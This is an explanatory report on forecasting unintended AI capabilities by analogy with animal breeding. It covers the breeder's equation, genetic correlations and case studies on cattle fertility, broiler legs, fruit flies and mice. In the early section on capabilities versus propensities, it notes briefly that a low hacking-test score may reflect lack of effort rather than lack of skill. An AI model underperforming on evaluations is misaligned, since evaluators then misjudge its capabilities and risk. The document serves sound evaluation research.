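# Predicting unintended capabilities that arise as side effects of training for other skills

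## The forecasting question and the breeder's equation

Training an AI model for one skill often changes its other skills. A model trained to write software may also get better at mathematics, or at breaking into computers. A side-effect capability is one that appears or improves even though training did not target it. Many of these side effects are welcome, but some are dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, systems that write working code also help people create malware. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

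The forecasting question is whether anyone can predict, from a plan to train a model for skill X, how much skill Y will change. According to the same Safety Report, managing AI is technically difficult partly because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and the inner workings of models remain poorly understood.

Animal and plant breeders have had a similar problem for much longer. Sztepanacz (2025), in *Introduction to Multivariate Quantitative Genetics*, quotes Charles Darwin's 1859 remark that a breeder who keeps selecting for one peculiarity "will almost certainly unconsciously modify other parts of the structure". Darwin's examples included hairless dogs, which have imperfect teeth. In the twentieth century, researchers in quantitative genetics, the statistical study of traits that many genes affect, developed a way to calculate these side effects. Breeders measure how traits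 vary together among relatives, then use this to predict how much the other traits will change when they select on one. They can do this without knowing what any single gene does, which makes the method interesting for neural networks. No published study appears to forecast AI capabilities with a breeder's table of covariances, so anyone making the comparison has to draw on two separate literatures.

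Throughout this report, a capability is what a model can do when it tries, and a behaviour, or propensity, is what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a computer virus but still decline every request for one. Further training that weakens the refusals changes the behaviour but can leave the capability unchanged. The distinction also affects testing, because a low score on a hacking test can come from lack of skill or lack of effort.

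### How developers train and test a model

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. A model's skills largely share these weights, so adjusting them to improve one skill can disturb another.

Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, a model goes through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and a language model mostly learns to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

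Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer fine-tuning a general model on a large collection of radiological images.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, a program or people score them, and the training procedure makes the better attempts more likely. A program can often score attempts at mathematics and programming tasks because it can check whether an answer is correct.

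Whether training "targeted" a skill is clearer in some of these stages than in others. RL on algebra problems obviously targets algebra. Pretraining aims only at prediction, so in that sense nearly every particular skill of a base model is a side effect, although developers do choose the data with some skills in mind. The forecasting question is therefore most precise for a planned run with a definite aim. For example, if a developer doubles the amount of RL on algebra, how does the model's skill at chemistry change?

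To find out, the developer needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks measure AI systems as scales and milk records measure livestock, but they have known faults. Scores are too high when the training data included the test questions. The Safety Report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. A correct forecast of a model's hacking score is therefore only part of a forecast of how much harm it could do.

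### Three versions of the question

A request for a forecast can mean several things, and a method that serves for one may be useless for another.

The most modest version of the forecasting question is how far a known skill will move. Skill Y is already on the developer's list and has a benchmark, and the forecast is a change in points with a margin of error. Anyone can check it by running the benchmark before and after training.

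Regulators and safety teams usually care more about when a skill will cross a dangerous level. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code from July 2025 for complying with the European Union's AI Act, covers this kind of forecast. Companies that sign the code sort the most serious risks into tiers and commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution and may draw on surveys and pooled forecasts, but it must include its assumptions and uncertainties. A timing forecast inherits all the errors of the size forecast it is based on, and it also depends on somebody's judgement about which score counts as dangerous.

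Forecasting is hardest for skills that nobody has listed. These skills have no benchmark or starting score, and a developer would have to think of one before checking a forecast about it.

### Variance, heritability and the direct response

Suppose a breeder weighs every bird in a flock. The weights differ, and the variance measures by how much: take each bird's distance from the mean, square it, and average the squares. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, σ, which has the same units as the trait. Geneticists call the measured value of a trait the phenotype, so the variance of the measured weights is the phenotypic variance, σ²_P. (A plain σ below always means the phenotypic standard deviation.)

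Some of this variance comes from food, disease and luck, and some from genes. Not all of the genetic part passes predictably to offspring, because some gene variants have their effect only in combination with others, and sexual reproduction breaks up these combinations. The predictable part is the additive one, which comes from the sum of the average effects of all the variants a bird carries. This sum is called the bird's breeding value, A. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* bases its whole treatment on the fact that, when very many genes each have a tiny effect, an offspring's expected breeding value is the average of its two parents' breeding values.

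Heritability, h², is the share of a trait's variance that comes from differences in breeding value:

h² = σ²_A / σ²_P

Most traits have heritabilities between 20 and 60 percent, according to Sztepanacz, and body measurements are more heritable than traits closely tied to survival and reproduction. The square root of heritability, h, is the correlation between an animal's phenotype and its breeding value, so it measures how well the animal's own record predicts what it will pass on.

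Now the breeder keeps only the heaviest birds as parents. The selection differential, S, is the mean weight of these parents minus the mean weight of the whole flock. Dividing S by σ gives the selection intensity, i, which can be compared across traits with different units. If the trait follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, i depends only on the fraction of birds kept. *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* (Walsh, 2016) gives the formula for this case, in which i equals the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff divided by the fraction kept. For the top fifth of the flock, the cutoff is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean and the curve's height there is 0.28, so i = 0.28 / 0.20 = 1.4. Keeping only the top 5 percent would give i = 2.06.

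The offspring retain only part of their parents' advantage, because some of it was good feed and good luck. The part they retain is h². This gives the breeder's equation:

R = h² S = i h² σ

R, the direct response, is the offspring's mean minus the mean of the flock before selection. Karl Pearson had elements of the equation in 1903, and Jay Lush popularised it among breeders in the 1930s.

### Genetic correlation and the correlated response

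The same birds also have a second trait, Y, that the breeder does not select for. The forecast for Y depends on the genetic correlation, r_A, which is the correlation between the birds' breeding values for X and Y and ranges from -1 to 1. The phenotypic correlation, r_P, between the measurements of X and Y is the wrong number to use because it can also reflect effects that are not inherited. For example, heavy birds may lay large eggs simply because good feeding increases both weight and egg size, and chicks do not inherit their parents' feed.

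Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, shows how easily a forecaster can go wrong here. Trait X has a heritability of 0.5 and trait Y one of 0.3. Selection on X produces parents who are 10 units above average in X and, because the traits go together, 5 units above average in Y. It is tempting to multiply 5 by 0.3 and predict that Y will rise by 1.5 in the offspring. In fact Y may rise, fall or stay put, depending entirely on r_A. The two correlations are connected by

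r_P = h_X h_Y r_A + r_E √((1 − h²_X)(1 − h²_Y))

where r_E is the correlation between the non-inherited influences on the two traits. With high heritabilities the genetic term dominates. With low ones the environment does, and r_P then reveals little about r_A. In practice the two often have the same sign and a similar size, though there are exceptions.

Genetic correlation has two sources. One is pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. For example, a variant that speeds up growth may increase both weight and leg length. The other is linkage disequilibrium, in which variants of different genes occur together more often than they would by chance, for instance because the genes lie close together on a chromosome. If one variant raises X and the other raises Y, then X and Y rise together even though neither gene affects both.

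Under random mating, the association between physically unlinked genes halves each generation as reproduction reshuffles the chromosomes. Pleiotropy does not decay in this way, so forecasts based on it stay accurate for longer. A genetic correlation of zero does not prove that two traits have separate genes. Walsh notes that every gene could affect both traits and the correlation would still be zero if the effects had no consistent direction.

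The formula for the side effect follows in two steps. Selection on X raises the average breeding value for X by R_X, which equals i h_X σ_AX, where σ_AX is the standard deviation of breeding values for X. An animal whose breeding value for X is one unit higher has, on average, a breeding value for Y that is r_A σ_AY / σ_AX units higher. Multiplying the two expressions cancels σ_AX, and σ_AY is the same thing as h_Y σ_Y, so

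CR_Y = i h_X h_Y r_A σ_Y

CR_Y is the correlated response, the change in Y that comes with selection on X. The product h_X h_Y r_A, which breeders call the co-heritability, replaces the h² of the direct response. A side effect is large when selection is strong, both traits are heritable and the genetic correlation is far from zero.

Indirect selection can even improve a trait more than direct selection would. In an exercise on pine seedlings in the same lecture notes, growth has a heritability of 0.5 in the greenhouse and only 0.2 in the field, and the genetic correlation between the two is 0.8. With these values, selection in the greenhouse improves growth in the field about 1.26 times as much as equally strong selection in the field.

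### Many traits at once

With more than two traits, or with selection on several together, breeders write the calculation in matrix form:

Δz = Gβ

Δz lists the change in each trait's mean from one generation to the next. The G matrix is a square table with the additive genetic variance of each trait on its diagonal and the additive genetic covariance of each pair of traits elsewhere. A covariance is a correlation times the two standard deviations, here r_A σ_AX σ_AY.

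The selection gradient, β, has one entry for each trait. The entry measures how strongly selection pushes directly on that trait with the others held fixed: it is the change in an animal's relative success as a parent for each extra unit of the trait. Breeders compute it as

β = P⁻¹S

S is now the list of selection differentials, P is the table of phenotypic variances and covariances, and P⁻¹ is the inverse of P. Multiplying by P⁻¹ is the matrix counterpart of dividing by a number, and it removes from each differential the part due to selection on other traits. Russell Lande published the equation in 1979. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) showed how to estimate β from data by a multiple regression of relative fitness on the traits.

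For two traits the matrix equation amounts to two lines:

ΔX = G_XX β_X + G_XY β_Y

ΔY = G_XY β_X + G_YY β_Y

In the line for Y, G_YY β_Y is the direct response and G_XY β_X is the correlated response to selection on X.

Treating traits one at a time can give badly wrong predictions. Walsh works through a case with oil, protein and yield, in which the selected parents differ from the population by -10, +10 and +100 units. The one-trait equation predicts changes of -4.5, +2.7 and +35.3 in the next generation. The matrix equation predicts -13.6, +12.3 and +65.1, so the side effects multiply the change in protein more than fourfold. Protein increases even though its selection gradient is negative, meaning that selection acts directly against it, because it is correlated with the other two traits.

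### How breeders estimate G

Nobody can observe a breeding value, so breeders infer the table from the resemblance between relatives. A parent passes half its genes to each offspring, so the covariance between a trait in parents and the same trait in their offspring is half the additive genetic variance. The covariance between trait X in parents and trait Y in offspring is likewise half the additive genetic covariance of X and Y. For half-siblings, the fraction is a quarter in both cases.

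An exercise in Walsh estimates the genetic correlation between milk yield and fat percentage from data on cows and their daughters. With yield measured in units of 100 kg, its variance among the mothers is 68 and its mother-daughter covariance is 7.8. Doubling the covariance gives an additive variance of 15.6, and so a heritability of 0.23. The same steps give fat percentage an additive variance of 0.07 and a heritability of 0.64. The covariance between one trait in the mothers and the other in the daughters is -0.20 or -0.18, depending on which trait is taken from the mothers. Averaging these and doubling the result gives a genetic covariance of -0.38, and dividing that by √(15.6 × 0.07) gives a genetic correlation of -0.36. A breeder who selects these cows for yield alone should therefore expect fat percentage to fall. The phenotypic correlation, at -0.20, is weaker than the genetic one.

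Breeders now usually fit one statistical model to a whole pedigree, or to relatedness calculated from DNA. Another way to estimate r_A is a selection experiment, in which the experimenter starts from one population, selects some lines on X and others on Y, and measures both responses in each. The product of the two ratios CR_X/R_X and CR_Y/R_Y equals r_A². Walsh gives results for fruit flies after 25 generations of selection on the number of bristles on the abdomen or on the side of the thorax. The ratios were 11.1/31.0 and 13.6/35.5, which makes r_A about 0.37.

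All these estimates are hard to obtain. Genetic correlations have very large sampling errors, so precise values usually require extremely large experiments. The number of genetic parameters also grows quickly with the number of traits, from three for two traits to 55 for ten and 5,050 for a hundred.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, X is a bird's body weight and Y is the feed it eats per week, both in grams. The breeder keeps the heaviest 20 percent of the flock, so i = 1.4, and the genetic correlation is 0.5.

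| Quantity | X (weight) | Y (feed) |
|---|---|---|
| Phenotypic standard deviation, σ | 20 | 10 |
| Heritability, h² | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Square root of heritability, h | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of breeding values, σ_A = hσ | 12 | 5 |
| Additive genetic variance, σ²_A | 144 | 25 |

The direct response is R = 1.4 × 0.36 × 20 = 10.08 grams. The correlated response is CR_Y = 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.1 grams. After one generation, the birds are on average about ten grams heavier and eat about two grams more feed a week, although the breeder selected only for weight.

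For the matrix form, the genetic covariance is 0.5 × 12 × 5 = 30, and so

G = [[144, 30], [30, 25]]

The selection differential for weight is 1.4 × 20 = 28 grams. Dividing this by the phenotypic variance, 400, gives 0.07. Selection does not act directly on feed, so β = (0.07, 0). The responses are therefore ΔX = 144 × 0.07 = 10.08 and ΔY = 30 × 0.07 = 2.1, as before.

The selected parents can eat more than the flock average even though β is zero for feed. Suppose the phenotypic correlation between the traits is 0.4. The phenotypic covariance is then 80, and the parents eat 80 × 0.07 = 5.6 grams more than average. Multiplying S = (28, 5.6) by P⁻¹ gives β = (0.07, 0) again. Applying the one-trait equation to feed would give a response of 0.25 × 5.6 = 1.4 grams, which is a third too low.

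The matrix form can also be used to calculate how much weight gain the breeder gives up by preventing the side effect. To hold feed constant, the breeder has to select against it, with a β_Y that solves 30 × 0.07 + 25 β_Y = 0, which gives β_Y = −0.084. The gain in weight then falls to 144 × 0.07 − 30 × 0.084 = 7.56 grams. With a genetic correlation of 0.5 and the same direct selection on weight, holding feed constant therefore reduces the gain in weight by a quarter.

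Dividing the distance to a threshold by the predicted change per generation gives a forecast of when the threshold will be crossed, and this forecast depends heavily on r_A. Suppose trouble begins when feed has risen by 10 grams. At 2.1 grams per generation, this takes about five generations. If the true genetic correlation is 0.75, it takes just over three, and if it is 0.25, it takes between nine and ten. Errors of that size in r_A are common, so a forecast that is usable for the next generation can be very imprecise about when the threshold will be crossed.

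### What the equations assume

The equations assume that many genes each have a small additive effect. Offspring values then rise linearly with parental values, and the breeder needs only the parents' mean to predict the offspring's mean. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* illustrates how, when the relationship isn't linear, two groups of parents with the same mean but different spreads can have offspring with different means. A single gene of large effect, with one variant dominant over the other, is enough to make the relationship nonlinear.

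Strictly, the prediction holds for only one generation from a population that has not been under selection, though in practice it generally works for several. Selection reduces variation from the start because parents from the top fifth resemble each other more than birds in the whole population do. In the worked example, the standard correction for this lowers the additive variance of weight from 144 to about 124. Equally strong selection in the second generation then adds 8.9 grams instead of 10.08, even though no gene has yet become noticeably more or less common.

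G also has to stay constant, but over longer periods it changes. Mutation and chance changes in gene frequency alter the matrix unpredictably within tens to hundreds of generations, even without selection, according to *Variation in mutational (co)variances*. Selection can even change the sign of an entry. If a breeder selects for X and Y together, the variants that improve both spread until every animal has them and they no longer contribute variation. The remaining variation comes from variants that help one trait and harm the other, so an initially positive genetic correlation shifts towards negative.

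Finally, the breeder must choose and measure the traits beforehand. If an omitted trait is under selection, it makes the forecasts for the measured traits unreliable. According to the textbook chapter, the response is completely unpredictable unless the breeder accounts for such selection, and it may even reverse. Natural selection can cause this without the breeder noticing, for example when the heaviest birds are also the least fertile.

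If nothing selects directly on the missing trait, the other forecasts remain sound, but the missing trait changes without being forecast. In the example, weight and feed would change by 10.08 and 2.1 grams whether or not the same genes also made the birds more aggressive. If the breeder had recorded aggression, a third row in G would have given its response too. Without that row, no amount of data on weight and feed can reveal that there is a third trait to worry about. The breeder's method can therefore predict the size of a side effect and, more loosely, its timing, but only for skills that someone has listed.

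## Breeding animals for one trait: how well the side effects were forecast

Farm and laboratory animals test different parts of the breeder's method. On farms, the main question is whether anyone was tracking the trait that later went wrong. In the laboratory, researchers choose the traits in advance and keep unselected animals for comparison, so they can check how accurate a forecast is and how long it stays accurate.

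### Milk yield and fertility in dairy cattle

The average Dutch cow gave 4,029 kg of milk per lactation in 1950 and 7,220 kg in 1996, according to *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998). Better feeding and housing explain part of the increase, but milk yield also has a heritability of about 0.20 to 0.35, and breeders selected for it intensively. According to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, they selected only on milk traits and expected better management to make up for any genetic loss of fertility. It did not, and both the cows' breeding values for fertility and their actual fertility fell markedly.

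Geneticists had estimated the relevant correlations well before this policy changed. Rauw and colleagues collected estimates of the genetic correlation between 305-day milk yield and several measures of fertility. For each measure in the table, a higher number means a less fertile cow, so a positive correlation is unfavourable.

| Measure, first lactation | Number of estimates | Genetic correlation with milk yield |
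|---|---|---|
| Days from calving to first insemination | 6 | 0.01 to 0.48 |
| Days open (from calving to the next conception) | 5 | 0.37 to 0.68 |
| Inseminations per conception | 3 | 0.12 to 0.67 |
| Days from one calving to the next | 3 | 0.32 to 0.66 |

All 17 estimates have the unfavourable sign. The oldest study in the collection, from 1981, estimated the correlation with days open at 0.62. According to *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows*, selection indexes, the formulas that rank animals on several traits at once, did not include fertility until 2003, about two decades after it became possible to forecast the correct sign.

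Poor measurement caused part of the delay. According to *Estimation of Genetic Parameters for Female Fertility Traits*, breeding organisations had suggested including fertility for years but lacked precise measures that did not depend on farmers' decisions. For example, a farmer who waits longer before inseminating a high-yielding cow increases her days open (the time from calving to conception) even if she is fertile. Some farms also recorded only the last insemination, leaving out earlier unsuccessful ones.

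The low heritability of fertility also made the decline easy to miss. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* gives US estimates for the daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period. The rate has a heritability of 0.04 and a genetic correlation of -0.18 with protein yield. If protein yield has a heritability of 0.3, one generation of selection on it with an intensity of 1 raises it by 0.3 standard deviations and lowers the pregnancy rate by √0.3 × √0.04 × 0.18 = 0.02 standard deviations. Better feed or veterinary care could easily hide such a small change. After ten generations the loss would be 0.2 standard deviations, or nearly 0.7 if the correlation were as strong as the 1981 estimate for days open.

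Selection experiments support the direction of the side effect but disagree widely about its size. Rauw and colleagues list four that compared cows from a high-milk line with a control line:

- In a 17-year experiment with 1,056 observations on Jersey cows, the high-milk line gave 1,066 kg more milk in the first lactation and took 11 days longer to conceive. That is one extra day for every 97 kg.
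- In the last generation of a 20-year Holstein experiment, the differences were 3,902 kg and 143 days, or one day for every 27 kg. This comparison included only 20 cows.
- A 16-year experiment with 625 observations on Holsteins found no significant difference between the lines in the trend of days open.
- A 19-year Holstein experiment found no significant difference in the time to first oestrus or the number of inseminations.

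Researchers still disagree about whether selection for milk directly harmed fertility or fertility declined because nobody selected for it. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* reports small correlations, statistically indistinguishable from zero, between milk yield and two fertility traits. It also cites a finding that herds producing over 10,000 kg per lactation were more fertile than lower-producing herds, largely because of better management. Comparing herds provides weak evidence about genetics, however, since good farmers can raise both yield and fertility.

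*Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* looked for traces of the 40 years of selection for milk since 1964. It found signs of selection in 234 regions of the genome, and 125 of these contained or lay near a total of 198 genes with known roles in fertility. This is weak evidence by itself, because a gene can lie near a selected region without having changed fertility. But it fits the mostly unfavourable correlations between milk yield and fertility, which *Genetic Insights*, a recent study of first-lactation cows in subtropical regions, found again. Some genetic link between the two traits therefore seems likely.

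The link may also have become stronger as yields rose. Rauw and colleagues cite an earlier review that found little or no association between milk yield and fertility in data from before 1970, but more frequent unfavourable associations after 1975. These associations were phenotypic, but if the genetic correlation changed in the same way, a breeder who measured it carefully in 1960 would have forecast no harm.

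Rauw and colleagues attribute such side effects to an animal's limited resources. After calving, a high-yielding cow usually can't eat enough to cover the energy in her milk, so she draws on her body reserves, which can delay ovulation. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* adds that extra feed can postpone such trade-offs until resources run short again. On this account, a side effect can stay small for years and then grow.

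Breeders responded by changing what they selected for, which Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch educational site, calls "corrective breeding". From around 2000, they shifted their attention from milk towards health and reproduction, and from about 2010, using DNA to estimate breeding values made balanced improvement easier. Such improvement is possible because the genetic correlation between protein yield and pregnancy rate is weak, at -0.18. Differences in breeding value for protein yield therefore account for only about 3 percent of the variation in breeding value for pregnancy rate, and many bulls are good for both.

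### Growth and leg disorders in broiler chickens

Broilers, which are chickens raised for meat, gained 21 grams a day in the Netherlands in 1965 and 45 grams a day in 1996, according to Rauw and colleagues. Growth has a heritability of around 0.40, and selection accounted for about 85 to 90 percent of the increase in body weight.

Leg disorders became much more common in fast-growing birds. In one comparison, researchers raised a commercial strain from 1991 alongside birds from a 1957 population that had mated at random ever since. Tibial dyschondroplasia, a disorder in which cartilage at the top of the shin bone fails to turn into bone normally, affected 47.5 percent of the modern birds and 1.2 percent of the older type. By 42 days, 9.7 percent of the modern birds and 2.2 percent of the older type had died. The two strains did not come from the same original population, so part of the gap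 may have existed before 1957.

A comparison between two selected lines gives similar results. Severe dyschondroplasia affected 28 percent of males in a line selected for body weight at six weeks, and 3 percent in a line selected for using less feed per kilogram of growth. Rauw and colleagues' evidence on broiler legs consists of such comparisons and doesn't include an estimated genetic correlation between growth and leg disorders. The comparisons strongly suggest that selection for growth harmed the birds' legs, but they don't test the breeder's forecast, because that requires an estimate of the correlation from before selection began.

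Pigs provide something closer to a test of such forecasts. Three estimates of the genetic correlation between daily growth and leg score range from -0.26 to -0.39, where a low score means weak legs, which implies that selection for growth should weaken the legs. Among boars selected for fast lean growth, 29.5 percent had weak forelegs and 41.5 percent had weak rear legs, compared with 18.4 and 28.1 percent of unselected boars. In another experiment, however, five generations of selection had no significant effect on the soundness of the front legs, although the lines differed very strongly in selection for growth.

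Research on sows shows how incomplete records can hide a side effect. Researchers tested whether growth and low backfat were genetically linked to the time sows took to farrow again after weaning a litter. They found no clear link among the sows that farrowed again. But farmers had culled other sows, many presumably because they did not come back into heat. When the researchers counted the culled sows as having a long interval, the relationships became consistently unfavourable and mostly significant.

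Some other side effects involved traits that a breeder was unlikely to have listed at all:

- **Appetite control.** Day-old chicks from a low-weight line could take in 150 percent more feed than they ate voluntarily when researchers force-fed them. Chicks from the high-weight line could take in no extra feed, which suggests that they already ate until their guts were full. A breeder with feed intake in the G matrix might have predicted bigger meals, but not the loss of the mechanism that ends a meal.
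- **Mating.** Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the hens, so breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination.
- **Ascites.** This build-up of fluid in the abdomen used to occur in chickens at high altitude, where oxygen is scarce. Since about 1980 it has also occurred at sea level, probably because the hearts and lungs of fast-growing birds cannot supply enough oxygen.

The severity of such effects also depends on the type of farm. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, conclude that the trade-offs are often more pronounced in intensive systems. A genetic correlation from one type of farm may therefore be a poor predictor of side effects on another.

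### Testing forecasts on flies and mice

Fruit-fly bristles are a favourable case for the breeder's method because researchers can count them quickly and accurately, and the variation is largely additive, with heritabilities of about 0.5 (Mackay and Lyman, 2005). *An experimental check on quantitative genetical theory I. Short-term responses to selection* (Clayton, Morris and Robertson, 1957) tested the theory of direct responses on them. In a companion paper from the same year, Clayton, Knight, Morris and Robertson tested correlated responses. They selected some lines for more bristles on the abdomen and others for fewer, and also counted the bristles on the side of the thorax.

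A textbook table published by Macmillan gives a genetic correlation of 0.41 between the numbers of abdominal and thoracic bristles. With heritabilities of 0.5, the formula predicts that each unit of selection intensity on abdominal bristles changes their number by 0.5 standard deviations and the number of thoracic bristles by 0.5 × 0.41, or about 0.2. The predicted side effect is equally large whether selection is for more or fewer abdominal bristles. Thoracic bristles generally increased in the lines selected for more abdominal bristles, but their number did not change in the lines selected for fewer. *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection* (Bohren, Hill and Robertson, 1966) summarises this result and several like it.

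The bristle results were also erratic, and the experimenters suspected genetic drift. In a small population, drift makes gene variants more or less common by chance, because a few parents can't pass on a perfect sample of the population's genes. Drift can change a trait whether or not selection does, so it distorts a small correlated response proportionally more than a large direct one.

Other forecasts were accurate. In a 1953 experiment, Reeve and Robertson selected some flies for wing length and others for thorax length. The genetic correlation they had estimated in the original population agreed well with the realised genetic correlation, which they calculated from the flies' responses to selection.

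*Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition* (Falconer, 1960) describes an experiment in which a forecast worked at first and then failed. Falconer selected one line of mice for growth on a rich diet and another for growth on a poor one, and in every generation raised some animals from each line on the other diet. Growth on each diet was treated as a separate trait, and each line gave its own estimate of the genetic correlation between the two traits. If the theory holds, the two estimates should be equal.

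The correlations were 0.67 and 0.65 for the first four generations, and 1.25 and -0.02 for generations 5 to 13. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the starting values no longer described the mice. Bohren and colleagues report that Falconer attributed the difference to changes caused by selection, and that the mice's phenotypic standard deviations had changed a great deal.

The asymmetry was smaller in one experiment on chickens. After four generations of selection, the realised correlation between body weight and breast angle was about 0.55 in the line selected for weight and 0.45 in the line selected for breast angle. Either line's correlation would have been adequate for forecasting the other line.

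### Why X and Y respond differently

According to the formula, selection on X should change Y by as many standard deviations as equally strong selection on Y changes X, because h_X h_Y r_A is the same in both cases. Bohren and colleagues used algebra and computer simulations to find out when this symmetry fails.

Their simulated population had four genes. One affected only X and one affected only Y. A shared gene had a variant that raised both traits, and an opposing gene had a variant that raised X but lowered Y. Only the shared and opposing genes contribute to the genetic covariance, which is a sum over genes:

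cov = Σ 2q(1 − q) a_X a_Y

Here q is the frequency of the variant in the population, and a_X and a_Y are the effects of one copy on the two traits. The factor 2q(1 − q) is largest when q is 0.5. It falls to zero when every animal has the variant or none does, because no variation is left.

In one of the simulations, every effect has a size of 1. The variants all start at a frequency of 0.5, except for the opposing gene's variant, which starts at 0.2. The genetic covariance is therefore

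2 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18

This is positive, so a breeder would forecast that selection on either trait raises the other.

Selection on X makes both variants more common, because both raise X. Each animal has two copies of each gene, so when a variant's frequency changes, a trait's average changes by twice the variant's effect on that trait times the change in frequency. Once every animal has both variants, Y has gained 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 from the shared gene and lost 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 from the opposing one, for a net change of -0.6.

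Selection on Y makes the shared gene's variant more common but eliminates the opposing one. X then gains 1.0 and loses only 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, a net change of +0.6.

The simulations ran for nine generations and gave nearly this result. Selection on X lowered Y by 0.39 standard deviations, and selection on Y raised X by 0.38. A breeder who applied the starting covariance throughout would have forecast an increase of about 0.57 in both cases. This forecast is too high for X and has the wrong sign for Y. Under the model's rules, selection on X raises Y slightly for two generations before lowering it, so an early check that supported the forecast would have been misleading.

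The same reasoning can explain the fruit-fly bristle result. If a variant that increases the number of both kinds of bristle has a frequency of 0.1, selection for more bristles can raise its frequency by 0.9, but selection for fewer can lower it by only 0.1. The number of thoracic bristles can then rise nine times as far as it can fall. Bohren and colleagues suggest that rare variants of this kind, with few or no opposing genes, could have produced the one-sided result.

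They conclude that forecasts of correlated responses should become unreliable sooner than forecasts of direct ones. The additive variance of a trait is a sum of positive terms, so a change in one gene often makes little difference to the total. The covariance can change more easily because it can be a small difference between large positive and negative terms, or can depend on only a few genes. In the example, one generation of selection on X reduces the covariance from 0.18 to 0.04, while the additive variance of X goes from 1.32 to 1.33. Forecasts are more reliable when the genetic correlation is close to 1, because nearly all the genes then affect both traits in the same direction.

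Real traits usually depend on many more than four genes, which delays the asymmetry but does not prevent it. With n genes of each kind instead of one, the asymmetry in the early generations is between 1/√n and 1/n as large. For 100 genes of each kind, it is between a tenth and a hundredth as large.

### The G matrix of mice selected for running

Careau, Wolak and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of the additive genetic variance–covariance matrix under continuous directional selection*, measured how selection affected a whole G matrix. They used data on 17,328 mice from a 31-generation experiment. Each mouse had a running wheel for six days. In four lines, the experimenters bred from the male and the female that ran the most in each family on days 5 and 6. In four control lines, they chose the parents at random.

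The researchers treated running on each day as a separate trait, which gave a G matrix with six rows. All the genetic covariances were positive and, as expected, running also increased on the first four days, although the experimenters had not selected for it. After about 20 generations the selected mice ran roughly 2.5 times as far per day as the controls. They then stopped improving, although selection continued.

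Selection changed G within the first four generations. Across the three periods into which the researchers divided the experiment, they found the following ranges:

| Entries in G | Control lines | Selected lines |
|---|---|---|
| Additive variances | 0.167 to 0.307 | 0.073 to 0.118 |
| Additive covariances | 0.112 to 0.219 | 0.026 to 0.068 |

In the selected lines, the two ends of the range are 56 and 62 percent lower for the variances, and 77 and 69 percent lower for the covariances. This fits Bohren and colleagues' conclusion that covariances are more fragile. However, Careau and colleagues had rescaled each trait to a total variance of 1 in every line and generation. Total variance had grown in the selected lines, so the lower variances and covariances partly reflect that growth.

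Careau and colleagues tested how much the change in G mattered by putting the same selection gradients into the breeder's equation with each group's matrix. The predicted response was about a quarter as large with the selected lines' G as with the controls'. A forecast that kept using the original matrix would have been far too high on all six days.

Chance is unlikely to explain why all four selected lines had less genetic variation than the controls. If the lines had simply differed from the start, the probability of assigning the four lowest to selection would have been 0.014. The standard theory, which assumes many genes with tiny effects, also cannot account for the size of the change. It predicts that the entries of G fall by about 11 percent in ten generations, but the researchers observed reductions of 50 to 80 percent.

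Genes of large effect probably explain part of the gap. In two of the selected lines, the frequency of a "mini-muscle" variant changed sharply. A mouse with two copies has about half the normal hind-limb muscle mass, along with other changes that seem to help endurance running. A breeder can easily overlook a recessive variant like this while it is rare, because it has no visible effect in animals with one copy and contributes little to the measured variances. As it spreads, it can change several traits at once.

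Interactions between genes also cause errors, since a variant's effect can depend on which other variants an animal has. *Genetic analysis of the direct and correlated response to selection for chaetae* examined this in fruit flies selected for the number of small bristles. Interactions between chromosomes mattered relatively little for the bristles under selection, but more for the larger bristles that changed as a side effect. The additive equations therefore suited the side effect less well than the direct response.

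The G matrix does not always change so much. Careau and colleagues cite an experiment on thorax length in fruit flies in which the G matrix of flies selected for larger or smaller size did not appear to differ from that of the controls.

### How long a forecast lasts

In these experiments, forecasts of correlated responses stayed accurate for a few generations at best. Falconer's two estimates agreed for four generations and then diverged. In the running mice, G had already changed substantially by the fourth generation, although the side effects still had the predicted sign. The chicken experiment found only mild asymmetry, but it ran for only four generations.

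Forecasts can last much longer when the genes mostly act in the same direction. *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures* simulated 50 generations of selection on milk and fertility. In a scenario in which every selected variant improved both traits, the correlation between their breeding values fell from about 0.65 to 0.34 but stayed positive throughout. In Bohren and colleagues' example, the side effect reversed after two generations. A breeder therefore can't judge how long a forecast will last from the starting genetic correlation alone, and would also need to know which genes produce it, how common their variants are and whether some of them work against the rest.

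Forecasts can also fail for the trait being selected. In generations 21 to 31 of the running experiment, the breeder's equation predicted a statistically significant increase in running on days 5 and 6, even with the updated G matrix, but the mice ran no farther. Careau and colleagues suggest that unmeasured traits may have prevented an increase.

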